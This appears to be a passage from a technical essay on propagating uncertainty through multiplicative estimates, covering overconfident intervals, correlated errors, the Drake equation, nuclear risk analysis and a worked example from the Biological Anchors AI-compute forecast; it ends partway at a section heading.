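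The problem grows as factors are added only if all the inputs, or at least a fair share of them, are too narrow. If only one input is too narrow and the rest are calibrated, adding factors makes the problem smaller, because the uncertainty missing from that input becomes a smaller part of the total. With width ratios of 10 and a k of 1.5 for the one bad input, the output interval is too narrow by a factor of 3.2 when that input is alone, 2.0 when there are four inputs and 1.4 when there are sixteen.

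The same arithmetic applies to input intervals that are too wide. Someone who has read about overconfidence and overcorrects on every interval has a k below 1. With a k of 0.8 and nine inputs that each have a stated width ratio of 10, the output interval is four times too wide.

### Why the hit rate stays the same

The output interval contains the true value if the output's error is less than 1.645 times its stated log spread. Adding factors increases the size of the errors and the stated log spread in the same proportion. A sum of independent, centred normal errors is also normal and centred, and its standard deviation is k times the output's stated log spread, the same ratio as for each input. So the output interval has the same chance of containing the true value as each input interval, which is 73% when k is 1.5.

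When each input interval contains its true value 73% of the time, the output interval's hit rate need not be much lower than 73%, because the output interval can be right even when some input intervals are wrong. For example, one input can lie above its interval while two others are a little below their middles, and the product can still be close to the middle estimate. The chance that all the input intervals are right falls quickly, to 28% for four inputs and 0.6% for sixteen, but this isn't the output's hit rate. Even four calibrated 90% intervals would all be right only 66% of the time, and that doesn't lower the hit rate of their product's 90% interval to 66%.

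The hit rate depends on the errors being independent and centred. If the inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction, the hit rate falls as factors are added. Errors that are independent and centred but not normal are less of a problem, provided their variance is finite. The hit rate may drift for the first few factors, but as more are added the total error becomes closer to normal and the hit rate settles rather than falling towards zero.

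When the interval misses, however, it misses by a larger factor as inputs are added. With a stated width ratio of 10 and a k of 1.5, as before, a true value above the upper end of a single input's interval is typically 1.7 times that upper end. The factor is 2.9 for the product of four inputs and 8.4 for the product of sixteen. (These are averages on the log scale.) Calibrated intervals also miss by larger factors as the model grows, but the factor for sixteen inputs is only 3.2.

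Whether a too-narrow interval gets worse with more factors therefore depends on what the user does with it. A forecaster scored on the share of intervals that contain the truth would do equally badly with one factor or sixteen. If a company wanted a warehouse big enough for the true 95th percentile but sized it to the upper end of the interval, the warehouse would be about 1.8 times too small with one factor and ten times too small with sixteen. Each end of the interval is off by the square root of the missing width, because the two ends share it equally.

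### Outcomes in the tails

Besides the 5th and 95th percentiles, people may use a model to estimate the chance of an extreme outcome, such as the village running out of water tomorrow. A too-narrow spread distorts these probabilities more than it distorts the hit rate.

Suppose a model gives a 1% chance that the output exceeds some threshold. In a normal distribution, that threshold is 2.33 stated log spreads above the middle. If k is 1.5, the threshold is only 1.55 correct log spreads above the middle (2.33 ÷ 1.5), so the chance of exceeding it is 6%. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table.

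| Stated chance | Correct chance if k = 1.28 | If k = 1.5 | If k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 20% | 26% |
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 21% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 6% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3% |

The proportional error is larger for rarer outcomes. When k is 1.5, a stated chance of 10% is too low by a factor of two, and a stated 0.1% is too low by a factor of twenty. A stated chance of one in a million should be about 1 in 1,300. The error shrinks toward the middle of the distribution, where a stated 25% should be 33% and a stated 50% is correct.

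For the tank, the middle estimate was 8.4 days and the stated log spread was 0.375 OOM. One day is 0.92 OOM below the middle estimate, or 2.46 stated log spreads, so the chance that the tank lasts less than a day is 0.7%. A village council might reasonably ignore that risk. But if k is 1.5, the chance is 5%, and the council might want to order a water truck today.

The number of factors doesn't appear in the table because the stated probability already reflects it. The number matters if the threshold is fixed, for example at 100 times the middle estimate. With four inputs that each have a stated width ratio of 10, the stated chance of exceeding this threshold is 1 in 2,000 and the correct one is 1.4%, nearly 30 times as high. With sixteen such inputs, the stated chance is 5% and the correct one is 14%, less than three times as high. The stated chance is already much larger with sixteen inputs,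 which leaves less room for the correct one to be many times higher. So k probably matters more to someone who uses a model to dismiss a possibility than to someone who uses it to show that many things are possible.

All the figures in the table assume normal errors on the log scale. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found very fat tails in experts' percentage errors, with some forecasts wrong by many orders of magnitude, so the figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

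### Inputs of unequal width

In most models some inputs are much more uncertain than others, and they may need different values of k. The output's k is then an average of the input values, in which each one counts in proportion to its input's share of the stated squared log spread:

k(output) = √(w₁k₁² + w₂k₂² + …)

The shares w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. They are the same percentages as in the tank example, where daily use accounted for 66% of the uncertainty.

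Suppose a model has four inputs, three with a stated width ratio of 10 and one with a stated width ratio of 1,000. On the log scale, the widths are 1, 1, 1 and 3 orders of magnitude. Their squares add up to 12, of which the widest input contributes 9, or 75%, and each of the others contributes 1, or about 8%. The stated width ratio of the output is 10^√12, or about 2,900.

| Inputs that need a k of 1.5 | k of output | Correct width ratio of output | Too narrow by a factor of |
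|---|---|---|---|
| One of the narrow inputs | 1.05 | 4,400 | 1.5 |
| All three narrow inputs | 1.15 | 9,300 | 3.2 |
| The widest input only | 1.39 | 66,000 | 23 |
| All four | 1.5 | 157,000 | 54 |

Understating the width of one of the narrow inputs barely lowers the output interval's hit rate, which would still be 88%. Understating only the widest input lowers it to 76%, a far larger drop than understating the other three together would cause. A modeller with limited time to reconsider the intervals should spend most of it on the widest one, even if it already looks wide enough.

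The widest input may also be the one with the highest k. The executives whom Ben-David and colleagues studied lowered the bottom end of their intervals when the market was more uncertain, but not by enough, and their calibration was worst at those times. The economists in the Liberty Street Economics data were overconfident about the next year or two and slightly underconfident about the next few months. This evidence comes from only two fields and concerns changes in uncertainty over time rather than differences between the inputs of a model. But if the pattern holds more generally, assuming the same k for every input will understate how much the output narrows.

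A high k can also hide which input is the most important. Suppose two inputs each have a stated width ratio of 10, so each seems to account for half of the uncertainty. If one has a k of 2 and the other is calibrated (k = 1), the first actually accounts for 80% of the uncertainty. The output's k is √(0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 1.58, which is slightly above the simple average of 1.5 because squaring weights the larger value more.

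### Inputs given as single numbers

Entering an input as a single number gives it an interval of zero width. Its own k is then infinite, but the output's k is finite as long as at least one other input has an interval of nonzero width. The output's k is the square root of the ratio of the correct sum of squares to the sum for the inputs with nonzero widths.

If the modeller in the four-input example states every interval correctly but replaces one of the narrow ones with its middle value, the sum of squares falls from 12 to 11 and the output's k is √(12/11), or 1.04. Replacing the widest interval instead reduces the sum to 3, so k is 2 and the output's stated width ratio is 54 instead of 2,900. Modellers often fix an input because they don't know enough about it to give a range, so the input they fix is likely to be one that should have a wide interval.

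Fixing some inputs and giving the others too-narrow intervals both narrow the output, and the two effects multiply. If a model has equally uncertain inputs and half of them are entered as single numbers, the output's k is √2, or 1.41, even if the other intervals are the right width. If those intervals are also too narrow, with a k of 1.5, the output's k rises to √2 × 1.5 = 2.12, and its 90% interval contains the truth only 56% of the time.

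When every input is a single number, the model has no output interval. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that using single numbers in this way created the Fermi paradox. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 why nobody had seen any sign of extraterrestrial civilisations, given how many stars there are. Estimates of how many civilisations to expect usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate of star formation, the share of suitable planets on which life arises and the number of years a civilisation remains detectable. Most people who use it enter one best guess for each factor.

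"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy model to show what can go wrong when each factor is replaced by a single best guess. The model multiplies nine independent factors to give the probability that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the best guess for the product is one in a billion, which implies an expected 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. An empty galaxy would then seem astonishing, because its probability would be (1 − 10⁻⁹) to the power 10¹¹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

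Sandberg and his co-authors then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each factor at random from its range. The galaxy was empty in 21% of the draws.

Both calculations give the same average number of civilisations, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. What differs is how the possibilities are spread around that average. When the factors vary, the 90% interval for the expected number of civilisations runs from about 0.03 to 470, with a median of 9. A few draws with very high values keep the average at 100, while about a quarter of the draws give an expected number below one. (The squaring rule does well here even though the inputs are far from lognormal. It gives a width ratio of 19,000 for the product, and the exact figure is 17,000.)

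The gap between the median of 9 and the best guess of 100 comes from the shape of the inputs. A factor that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2 has a median of 0.1, but on the log scale it has a long tail towards zero, and the product of nine such factors is usually well below the product of their medians. So the toy model combines two effects, a missing spread and a middle estimate that is too high. If the factors had the same log spread but were lognormal with medians of 0.1, the chance that the expected number is below one would be about 6% instead of 25%. Either figure is enough to remove the paradox, and the missing spread alone accounts for most of the increase from 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

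Sandberg and colleagues also applied the idea to the Drake equation. They collected dozens of published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million, or 11 orders of magnitude. They then built new estimates by randomly picking a published value for each of the seven factors and multiplying the values. The median was still 100, but the low tail stretched over more than 30 orders of magnitude, and 30% of the new estimates were below one. The lowest estimates combine very low values for several factors that no single author had used together.

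They went on to estimate how many orders of magnitude the scientific uncertainty about each factor covers:

| Factor in the Drake equation | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Rate of star formation | 0.9 |
| Share of stars with planets | less than 1 |
| Habitable planets per system | 2 |
| Share of those planets on which life arises | 200 |
| Share of those on which intelligence develops | 3 |
| Share of intelligent civilisations that are detectable | 2 |
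| Years for which they are detectable | 8.3 |

This is an extreme case of one input dominating the rest. If the figures are treated as the widths of comparable intervals, the squaring rule gives 9.4 orders of magnitude for the other six factors together and 200.2 when the origin of life is included. A modeller who gave full ranges for those six but a single number for the origin of life would understate the output's log spread by a factor of about 21. The origin of life would still dominate if its range were cut from 200 orders of magnitude to 50, which would give a total of 50.9.

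The figure of 200 is a judgement based on how steeply the rate of a chemical process can fall as the molecules get larger. The squaring rule is also only a rough guide for this factor, because a share can't exceed 1 and nearly all the uncertainty is on the low side. But the conclusion is also supported by recombining the published estimates, which already gave a 30% chance of an expected number below one.

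Leaving a factor out of a model has the same effect as fixing it at 1. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, point out that the Drake equation omits how far away the civilisations are and how briefly humans have been listening (about 65 years). They included both in a ten-parameter model and varied the parameters in a Monte Carlo simulation. The median probability that Earth would have received a signal by now was below 42%, even with a high frequency of habitable planets. It was below 6% if life typically takes as long as it did on Earth to develop interstellar communication.

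## Errors that the inputs share

Adding factors leaves the output interval's hit rate unchanged only if the input errors are independent and centred, and in a forecast they often aren't. One person may have estimated all the inputs, perhaps from the same report or with the same optimism. The errors then tend to push the output in one direction, and the hit rate falls with each added factor, even if every input interval is the right width.

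Suppose each input has a log spread of 0.2 OOM. If the errors are independent, overestimates of some inputs offset underestimates of others, so the log spread of the product grows with the square root of the number of inputs, n. It is 0.4 OOM for four inputs and 0.8 for sixteen. If a single error moves all the inputs together, the log spread grows with n itself, reaching 0.8 OOM for four inputs and 3.2 for sixteen. Most models fall between these two cases, but the squaring rule and an ordinary simulation both assume independent errors.

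### How correlation widens the output

The correlation ρ between two errors on the log scale is 0 if they are independent, 1 if they always move together in proportion and −1 if they always move in opposite directions. The squaring rule worked because the term 2d₁d₂ averaged zero. With correlated errors, that term averages 2ρs₁s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the two log spreads.

If n inputs all have log spread s and every pair has the same correlation, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each adds 2ρs² to the variance:

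correct variance = ns² + n(n − 1)ρs² = ns² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A calculation that assumes independence gives ns², so the output's log spread should be larger by a factor of

k(output) = √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The next table gives the hit rate of the output's 90% interval when the inputs are individually calibrated and the modeller ignores the correlation.

| Inputs | k of output if ρ = 0.3 | Hit rate if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.6 | If ρ = 1 |
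|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.38 | 85% | 77% | 67% | 59% |
| 9 | 1.84 | 78% | 63% | 51% | 42% |
| 16 | 2.35 | 70% | 52% | 40% | 32% |

Ignoring the correlation between inputs affects the output interval's width more than its hit rate. If four inputs each have a width ratio of 10 and their pairwise correlation is 0.3, the output's width ratio should be 570, instead of the 100 obtained by assuming independence. With nine such inputs, it should be 340,000 instead of 1,000.

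Even a correlation of 0.3 between inputs can make a shared error the main source of the output's spread. The simplest way to get this correlation is for 30% of each input's squared log spread to come from an error common to all the inputs, and the other 70% from errors of its own. The common error then accounts for 63% of the output's squared log spread in a product of four inputs, and 87% in a product of sixteen. Its share grows with the number of inputs because their separate errors partly cancel, while the common error does not.

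In a forecast of effective compute, a shared error could come from expecting an AI boom. Someone who expects one may guess high for developers' spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency without noticing that all three guesses rest on the same belief. If learning that one guess was too high would make you lower the others, the inputs aren't independent.

If the inputs have unequal widths or powers, the sum of squares needs an extra term for each pair, equal to twice the correlation times the product of the pair's entries in the "spread × power" column. In the water tank example, the estimator judged both the diameter and the depth from the road, so both guesses are too low if the tank is further away than it looks. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the extra term is 2 × 0.5 × 0.183 × 0.121, or 0.022, which raises the sum of squares from 0.1405 to 0.163 and the output's width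 ratio from 17 to 21. The hit rate of the original interval would be 87%. Ignoring the correlation does little harm in this model because daily use is the most uncertain input, and its error is unrelated to the view from the road.

A modeller calculating ρ from data should take logarithms first. Lai, Rayner and Hutchinson (1998) give the formula that links the correlation of two lognormal quantities to the correlation of their logarithms. The correlation of the raw quantities is always smaller in size. If the logarithms have a correlation of 0.3, the correlation of the raw quantities is 0.25 when both width ratios are 10, and only 0.13 when both are 100. Using 0.13 in the formulas above would understate the problem by more than half.

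Usually there are no data on ρ, so its value is a guess. This is true even in fields that have worked on the problem for decades. Experts on earthquake risk at nuclear plants have long believed their method for handling correlation could be better, but according to a report for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, they have not agreed on how to improve it.

### One uncertain number used several times

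Suppose a cooling system fails only if two pumps of the same make both fail. Each fails with probability q, so the system fails with probability q², assuming that one pump's failure doesn't cause the other's. The value of q is uncertain, and it is estimated for both pumps from the same maintenance records, so an estimate that is too low for one pump is too low for both. A simulation that draws a separate value of q for each pump wrongly treats one unknown number as two.

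George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described this mistake in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). The correct procedure is to draw q once per run and use it for both pumps. The model then squares q, as it squares the diameter in the tank example, and drawing q separately for each pump would make the log spread too small by a factor of √2.

Nuclear engineers now speak of a "state-of-knowledge correlation". Two pumps may fail independently, but an analyst's estimates of their failure rates are correlated because the analyst knows the same things about both.

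Spacecraft engineers follow the same rule. *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis* (Collier and Reistle, 2024) gives the example of two similar components whose failure probability has a lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and an error factor of 5. With a separate draw for each component, the probability that both fail has a mean of 0.01 (0.1 × 0.1) and a 95th percentile of 0.037. With one shared draw, the mean is 0.026 and the 95th percentile is 0.096. The median is 0.0038 either way. Ignoring a shared error can therefore change the mean as well as the width, because the runs in which both values are high contribute heavily to the mean.

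Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, describes risk studies of whole nuclear power plants in which allowing for the shared errors made very little difference to the average estimated risk of core damage. One reason is that the total risk is a sum over many accident sequences, and only some of them involve several components of the same type. Another is that plants collect their own data, which reduces the number of estimates that come from a common source. Choi also warns that ignoring a shared error can make the probability of a combination of failures look negligible when it isn't, which can lead analysts to discard that combination.

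A forecast that consists of a single product gets much less of this protection. If the same number appears twice in that product, as an estimate based on the human brain does in a sequence from Cotra's Biological Anchors report, the forecast has no other sequences to dilute the effect.

### A bias that affects every input

A correlation of 0.3 means that the errors tend to go in the same direction, which could be up or down. Suppose that a modeller's middle guesses are all too low, each by half its input's log spread. For the coffee inputs, that is 0.09 OOM, or a factor of 1.23. The true values would then centre on about 49 drinkers, 2.5 cups and 12.3 grams, compared with guesses of 40, 2 and 10. Someone who checked these guesses one at a time would find little to object to.

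If n inputs each have a log spread of s and are all centred 0.5s too low, their biases add up to 0.5ns on the log scale, but the calculated log spread of the output is only √n × s. The output's centre is therefore too low by 0.5√n times its log spread, which is one log spread when there are four inputs. The upper end of a 90% interval should be 1.645 log spreads above the true centre, but here it is only 0.645 above, so the truth exceeds it 26% of the time. The truth falls below the lower end only 0.4% of the time, so the interval contains it 74% of the time.

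| Inputs | Output's middle is off by (log spreads) | Truth above upper end | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 13% | 86% |
| 4 | 1 | 26% | 74% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 44% | 56% |
| 16 | 2 | 64% | 36% |

Each input interval here is the right width and still contains its true value 86% of the time, which would be hard to tell from 90% without a long record. But the interval for the product of sixteen inputs misses the true product about two times in three. If each input had a width ratio of 4, as in the coffee example, the true product would typically be 29 times the middle estimate, while the interval would reach only 16 times that estimate. With eleven or more inputs, the typical true product lies outside the interval.

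Shared errors compound or cancel depending on the direction in which each one pushes the output. If an estimator guesses low for everything, including a divisor, the low divisor raises the output and partly offsets the other errors. An optimist, or someone who wants the answer to be large, will guess high for the multipliers and low for the divisors, so all the errors push the output up.

The table also applies when the direction of a modeller's bias is unknown, because guessing too high does as much damage as guessing too low. Suppose half of all modellers guess too high by half a log spread and the other half guess too low by the same amount. Across the whole group, the errors in any two inputs then have a correlation of 0.2. The same errors can therefore be described as bias in a single model or as correlation across many models. Describing them as bias is more useful when the direction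 can be worked out, because moving the middle of an interval is better than widening it around the wrong place.

### Shared errors combined with narrow intervals

People who state narrow intervals may well have shared errors too. If all the inputs need the same k, the two effects multiply:

k(output) = k(input) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With four inputs, a k of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.3, the output's k is 1.5 × 1.38, or 2.07. The table shows the hit rate with narrowness alone, with a correlation of 0.3, and with a common bias of half a stated log spread.

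| Inputs | k = 1.5 only | With ρ = 0.3 | With a common bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 70% |
| 4 | 73% | 57% | 63% |
| 9 | 73% | 45% | 52% |
| 16 | 73% | 36% | 40% |

The biased model with sixteen inputs captures the true value slightly more often when its input intervals are too narrow (40%) than when they are the right width (36%). This happens because the bias puts the typical true value outside the output interval, and larger errors occasionally bring it back in.

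Too-narrow input intervals and correlation between the inputs together narrow the output interval by more than the product of their separate effects. For four inputs with a stated width ratio of 10, narrowness alone makes the output interval too narrow by a factor of 10, and correlation alone by a factor of 5.7. Together they make it too narrow by a factor of about 140, rather than the product of 57, because the correlation acts on spreads that are already larger than stated. With both errors present, an outcome with a 1% chance in the model should have a chance of about 13%.

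A k of 1.5 may also be too low. If experts are as overconfident as Britton and colleagues think likely, k would be 2.44, and with four inputs and a correlation of 0.3, the output interval would contain the truth only 38% of the time.

A k calculated from someone's hit rate already includes any bias in that person's guesses, so a separate allowance for bias would count the same error twice and overcorrect. A separate allowance for correlation would not, because a hit rate for single intervals doesn't show whether the misses tend to occur together.

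### When the correlation can be ignored

Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, looked for rules of thumb for when correlations are worth the effort of estimating. They applied the standard error-propagation formulas to normal and lognormal inputs with linear correlations. Their best-known conclusion is that a risk assessor can "safely ignore" small correlations when estimating the mean of a simple function of the inputs.

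Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, list this among the myths of their field. They object that analysts have wrongly extended the result to non-linear functions, more complicated kinds of dependence and, worst of all, the tails of the distribution, which are usually the focus of a risk assessment. They don't dispute the result itself.

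Correlation between lognormal inputs leaves the median of their product unchanged. For two inputs with correlation ρ, it multiplies the mean of the product by exp(ρσ₁σ₂), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the log spreads in natural logarithms. A correlation of 0.3 raises the mean by 1% if both inputs have a width ratio of 2, but by 80% if both have a width ratio of 100. The rule is therefore sound for the mean when the inputs are fairly precise, but the inputs to forecasts often aren't.

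Ignoring a correlation also does more harm when there are more inputs. If two equally uncertain inputs have a correlation of 0.2, ignoring it lowers the hit rate of their product's interval from 90% to 87%, a drop that hardly anyone would notice. With sixteen such inputs, ignoring the same correlation in all 120 pairs lowers the hit rate to 59%.

Correlation matters less when one input is much more uncertain than the others. For three equally uncertain inputs with a correlation of 0.3, the hit rate is 81%. With the same correlation but width ratios of 2, 2 and 100, the hit rate is 87%, because the two narrow inputs can't add much to the widest one even when they move with it.

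The structure of the model can also determine whether dependence between inputs matters. Ferson and colleagues estimated how likely a tank is to burst when a pump fills it with compressed air. If all the parts fail independently, the chance is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ each time the system runs. They then dropped all assumptions about how the failure of one relay was related to failures elsewhere in the system, and the answer changed only in the fourth digit. That relay can burst the tank by failing on its own, so its probability is added to the others. But the pressure switch is dangerous only if one of its backups fails too, so the model multiplies two small probabilities. When they also dropped the assumptions about the switch and its backups, the chance could be as high as 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, nearly four times the original figure. Dependence mattered where the model multiplied, and a multiplicative forecast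 consists almost entirely of multiplication.

### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

A modeller who can't estimate the correlations could try a range of them and report the widest result. This doesn't cover every possibility, because a correlation only summarises how two quantities are related. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) considers how often the product of two lognormal inputs, A and B, exceeds 14. A has a median of 2 and a standard deviation that is 10% of its mean, while B has a median of 5 and a standard deviation that is 20% of its mean.

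The answer is 6.5% if A and B are independent and 13% if their logarithms are perfectly correlated. But Ferson shows that if nothing is known about how A and B are related, it could be anything from practically zero to 25%.

The upper limit can be derived without knowing how A and B are related. If the product exceeds 14, then either A exceeds 2.3 or B exceeds 14 ÷ 2.3, which is 6.09, since otherwise the product would be 14 at most. A exceeds 2.3 about 8% of the time and B exceeds 6.09 about 16% of the time, so the product exceeds 14 at most about 24% of the time. Ferson read his figure of 25% off a graph. Using other numbers in place of 2.3 gives other limits, and the lowest of them is the one to use. *Whereof one cannot speak*, by Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, describes how to do this for a whole distribution, and for inputs whose distributions are known only within limits.

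Perfect correlation isn't the worst case, because it pairs the highest values of A with the highest values of B, which produces some products far above 14. To get as many products as possible just above 14, the highest values of A must be paired with only moderately high values of B, and vice versa. No choice of ρ in an ordinary simulation produces this pattern.

For the same reason, a correlation of zero does not establish independence. Ferson and colleagues consider two whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25. The chance that their sum is below 14 is about 12% if the numbers are independent, but can be anywhere from zero to 40% if they are merely uncorrelated.

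Ferson and colleagues conclude that analysts should start with no assumption about dependence and add assumptions only as the evidence supports them. They call assuming independence without such evidence "wishful thinking". Their approach gives wider intervals. For two inputs that each have a width ratio of 10, the 95th percentile of the product is 5.1 times the middle estimate if the inputs are independent, 10 times if they are perfectly correlated and up to 15.5 times if any relationship is possible. Ferson and colleagues quote an earlier author's warning that such bounds can quickly become loose even in simple problems, but argue that anyone who wants a narrower answer should have to justify it.

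This is a reasonable standard for a regulator who must not underestimate a danger, but it suits a forecaster less well. Ferson's 1996 paper explicitly treats probabilities as frequencies in the world and objects to mixing in an analyst's beliefs, but a forecast of an unprecedented event consists largely of such beliefs. The worst case also requires an odd pattern of dependence that few real sources of error would produce. A common source or a common bias produces something much closer to ordinary positive correlation, so trying a few values of ρ probably covers most of the errors that matter to a forecaster. Assuming that ρ is exactly zero needs more justification than it usually receives.

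### Shared errors that cancel

Ferson and colleagues note that ignoring dependence sometimes makes the calculated spread too large instead of too small. In a multiplicative model, this happens when a shared error raises the output through one input and lowers it through another.

Suppose the villagers estimate how many buckets of water their tank holds and how many they use a day, each with a width ratio of 3. Someone converts both estimates to litres, guessing that a bucket holds 5 to 20 litres, which widens each ratio to 5.9. Dividing the volume by the daily use as if the two were independent gives a width ratio of 12 for the number of days the water will last. The correct width ratio is 4.7, because the bucket size appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The wider interval would contain the truth 99% of the time.

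If two equally uncertain inputs have a correlation of ρ, the correct log spread of their quotient is √(1 − ρ) times what the squaring rule gives. For their product, the factor is √(1 + ρ). The volume and the daily use have a correlation of 0.61, so the correct log spread of their quotient is 0.62 times the calculated one.

Ferson describes a related mistake in working backwards from a result. Suppose that the risk from a chemical equals a person's dose times its potency in that person, and that an analyst knows how risk and dose vary in a population but not how potency does. If the analyst estimates potency by drawing risk and dose separately and dividing one by the other, the spread of potency comes out too large, because risk already includes the variation in dose. In Ferson's numerical example, the spread in natural logarithms would be 0.22 instead of 0.17. The analyst can detect the error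 by multiplying the estimated potency by dose again, which gives more variation in risk than there was to begin with.

Negative correlation between two multipliers has the same effect. If the coffee buyer has a good idea of the total number of cups that an office like this one gets through, then guessing too many drinkers will go with guessing too few cups per drinker. With a correlation of −0.5 between those two inputs, the width ratio for the coffee order is 7 instead of 11. (With +0.5 it would be 16.)

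Parameters that come from fitting a line to data are often related in this way. The Paris equation, which engineers use to predict how fast a crack grows under stress, is a straight line on logarithmic scales. A fitted slope that is too steep usually comes with an intercept that is too low, so that the line still passes through the data. Drawing values for the two separately produces lines that miss the data. Annis (2017) calls the probabilities that result from ignoring such relationships "woefully inaccurate", and adds that even the trend can be wrong. The measurements used to fit a model can also have correlated errors. *Effect of correlated observation error on parameters, predictions, and uncertainty* (2013), from the US Geological Survey, found that ignoring these correlations can either raise or lower the calculated variance.

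Forecasts of effective compute could have this problem too. A forecaster might estimate total progress in AI with a width ratio of 10 and growth in computation with a width ratio of 4, then divide the first by the second to get algorithmic progress, with a width ratio of 15. If the forecaster then multiplies algorithmic progress by growth in computation and treats the two as independent, effective compute gets a width ratio of 21. It should be 10, because the multiplication only undoes the division.

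## Worked example: training compute in the Biological Anchors report

The Biological Anchors report uses one uncertain number twice in its product, and this time the two uses don't cancel. The report also combines several alternative models, which limits how much too-narrow input intervals can narrow its output.

This example uses *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) because few forecasts set out their inputs so fully, and its training requirement can be calculated by hand. The report is now out of date because it underestimated how fast effective compute would grow each year, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Even in 2020, Cotra's introductory post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, described the estimates as "very much in flux".

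### The formula and its inputs

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- **F** is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. Epoch AI explains a subjective second as the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words.
- **P** is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.
- **K × P^α** is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters. (This K has nothing to do with the widening factor k.)
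- **H** is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

H times the number of data points gives the total length of training in subjective seconds, and multiplying by F turns this into FLOP.

The formula leaves out the computation needed to simulate the model's training environment. According to a passage from Cotra's report quoted in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, running a video game takes a similar amount of computation to running the agent that plays it. Including the environment would therefore roughly double the total, adding about 0.3 OOM, which is small compared with the uncertainties below.

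The middle estimate for **F** is 10¹⁶, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the human brain. Cotra allowed about 3 OOM on either side to cover uncertainty about a transformative model's size relative to the brain. If that is a 90% interval, its log spread is 1.8 OOM. The brain's own computation is also uncertain, so this calculation assumes a log spread of 2 OOM for F as a whole. The result depends on this assumption more than on anything else.

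Cotra gave P the same distribution as F, shifted down by 1.5 OOM, so its middle is about 3 × 10¹⁴. This fixes the ratio of F to P at a single value, although the ratio could vary widely. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and Cotra expected a transformative model to run 0.1 to 10 times a second. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. If both ranges are 90% intervals and independent, the squaring rule gives about 0.4 to 260 instead. Fixing the ratio is almost harmless here, because including its uncertainty would raise the final log spread by only about 1%.

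**H.** Cotra considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once. But a transformative model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution may have needed whole generations to tell which of two brains was better at that. Cotra split the range into three hypotheses, each 3 OOM wide and uniform on the log scale:

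| Hypothesis | H, in subjective seconds | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Short Horizon | 1 to 1,000 | 32 seconds |
| Medium Horizon | 1,000 to 1 million | 8.8 hours |
| Long Horizon | 1 million to 1 billion | 1 year |

(Cotra's text puts the lower end of the long class at 8.8 hours, which fits neither its width nor its middle. Epoch AI's summary gives a million seconds.)

**K and α.** A reader's online replica of the model puts the data requirement for one trillion parameters at 10^11.2 data points, or about 160 billion, with a log spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The requirement grows with the number of parameters to the power α, which is normally distributed with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* (2023) later found a similar exponent in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, but a multiplier that can vary a lot between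 environments. This supports a fairly narrow range for α and a wide one for the rest of the data requirement.

### The log spread of one hypothesis

Under the Medium Horizon hypothesis, P is F divided by about 30, so P^α is proportional to F^0.8 when α is 0.8. Training computation is then proportional to F × F^0.8, or F^1.8, so F's log spread has to be multiplied by 1.8.

H's 3 OOM are the full range of a uniform distribution rather than a 90% interval, so the width is divided by √12 instead of the usual 3.29. This gives a standard deviation of 0.87 OOM.

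The effect of α depends on how far P is from one trillion, the model size for which the replica's data requirement is defined. The middle of P is 2.5 OOM above one trillion, so raising α by 0.2 adds 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 OOM.

| Input | Spread | Multiplier | Spread × multiplier | Squared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, which also sets P | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 12.96 | 80% |
| Data points at a trillion parameters | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 14% |
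| H | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 5% |
| α | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2% |

The squared standard deviations add up to 16.2, so the combined standard deviation is the square root, 4.0 OOM. The 90% interval is 3.29 times that, or about 13 OOM wide.

Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty in the neural network hypotheses, yet it contributes only 5% here, mostly because the split into three classes turned most of the uncertainty about H into differences between hypotheses. But even if a single class covered all 9 OOM, H would contribute less than F. H's log spread would be 2.6 OOM, compared with 2.0 for F, but F is counted 1.8 times, which raises its effective spread to 3.6 OOM.

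### Drawing F and P separately

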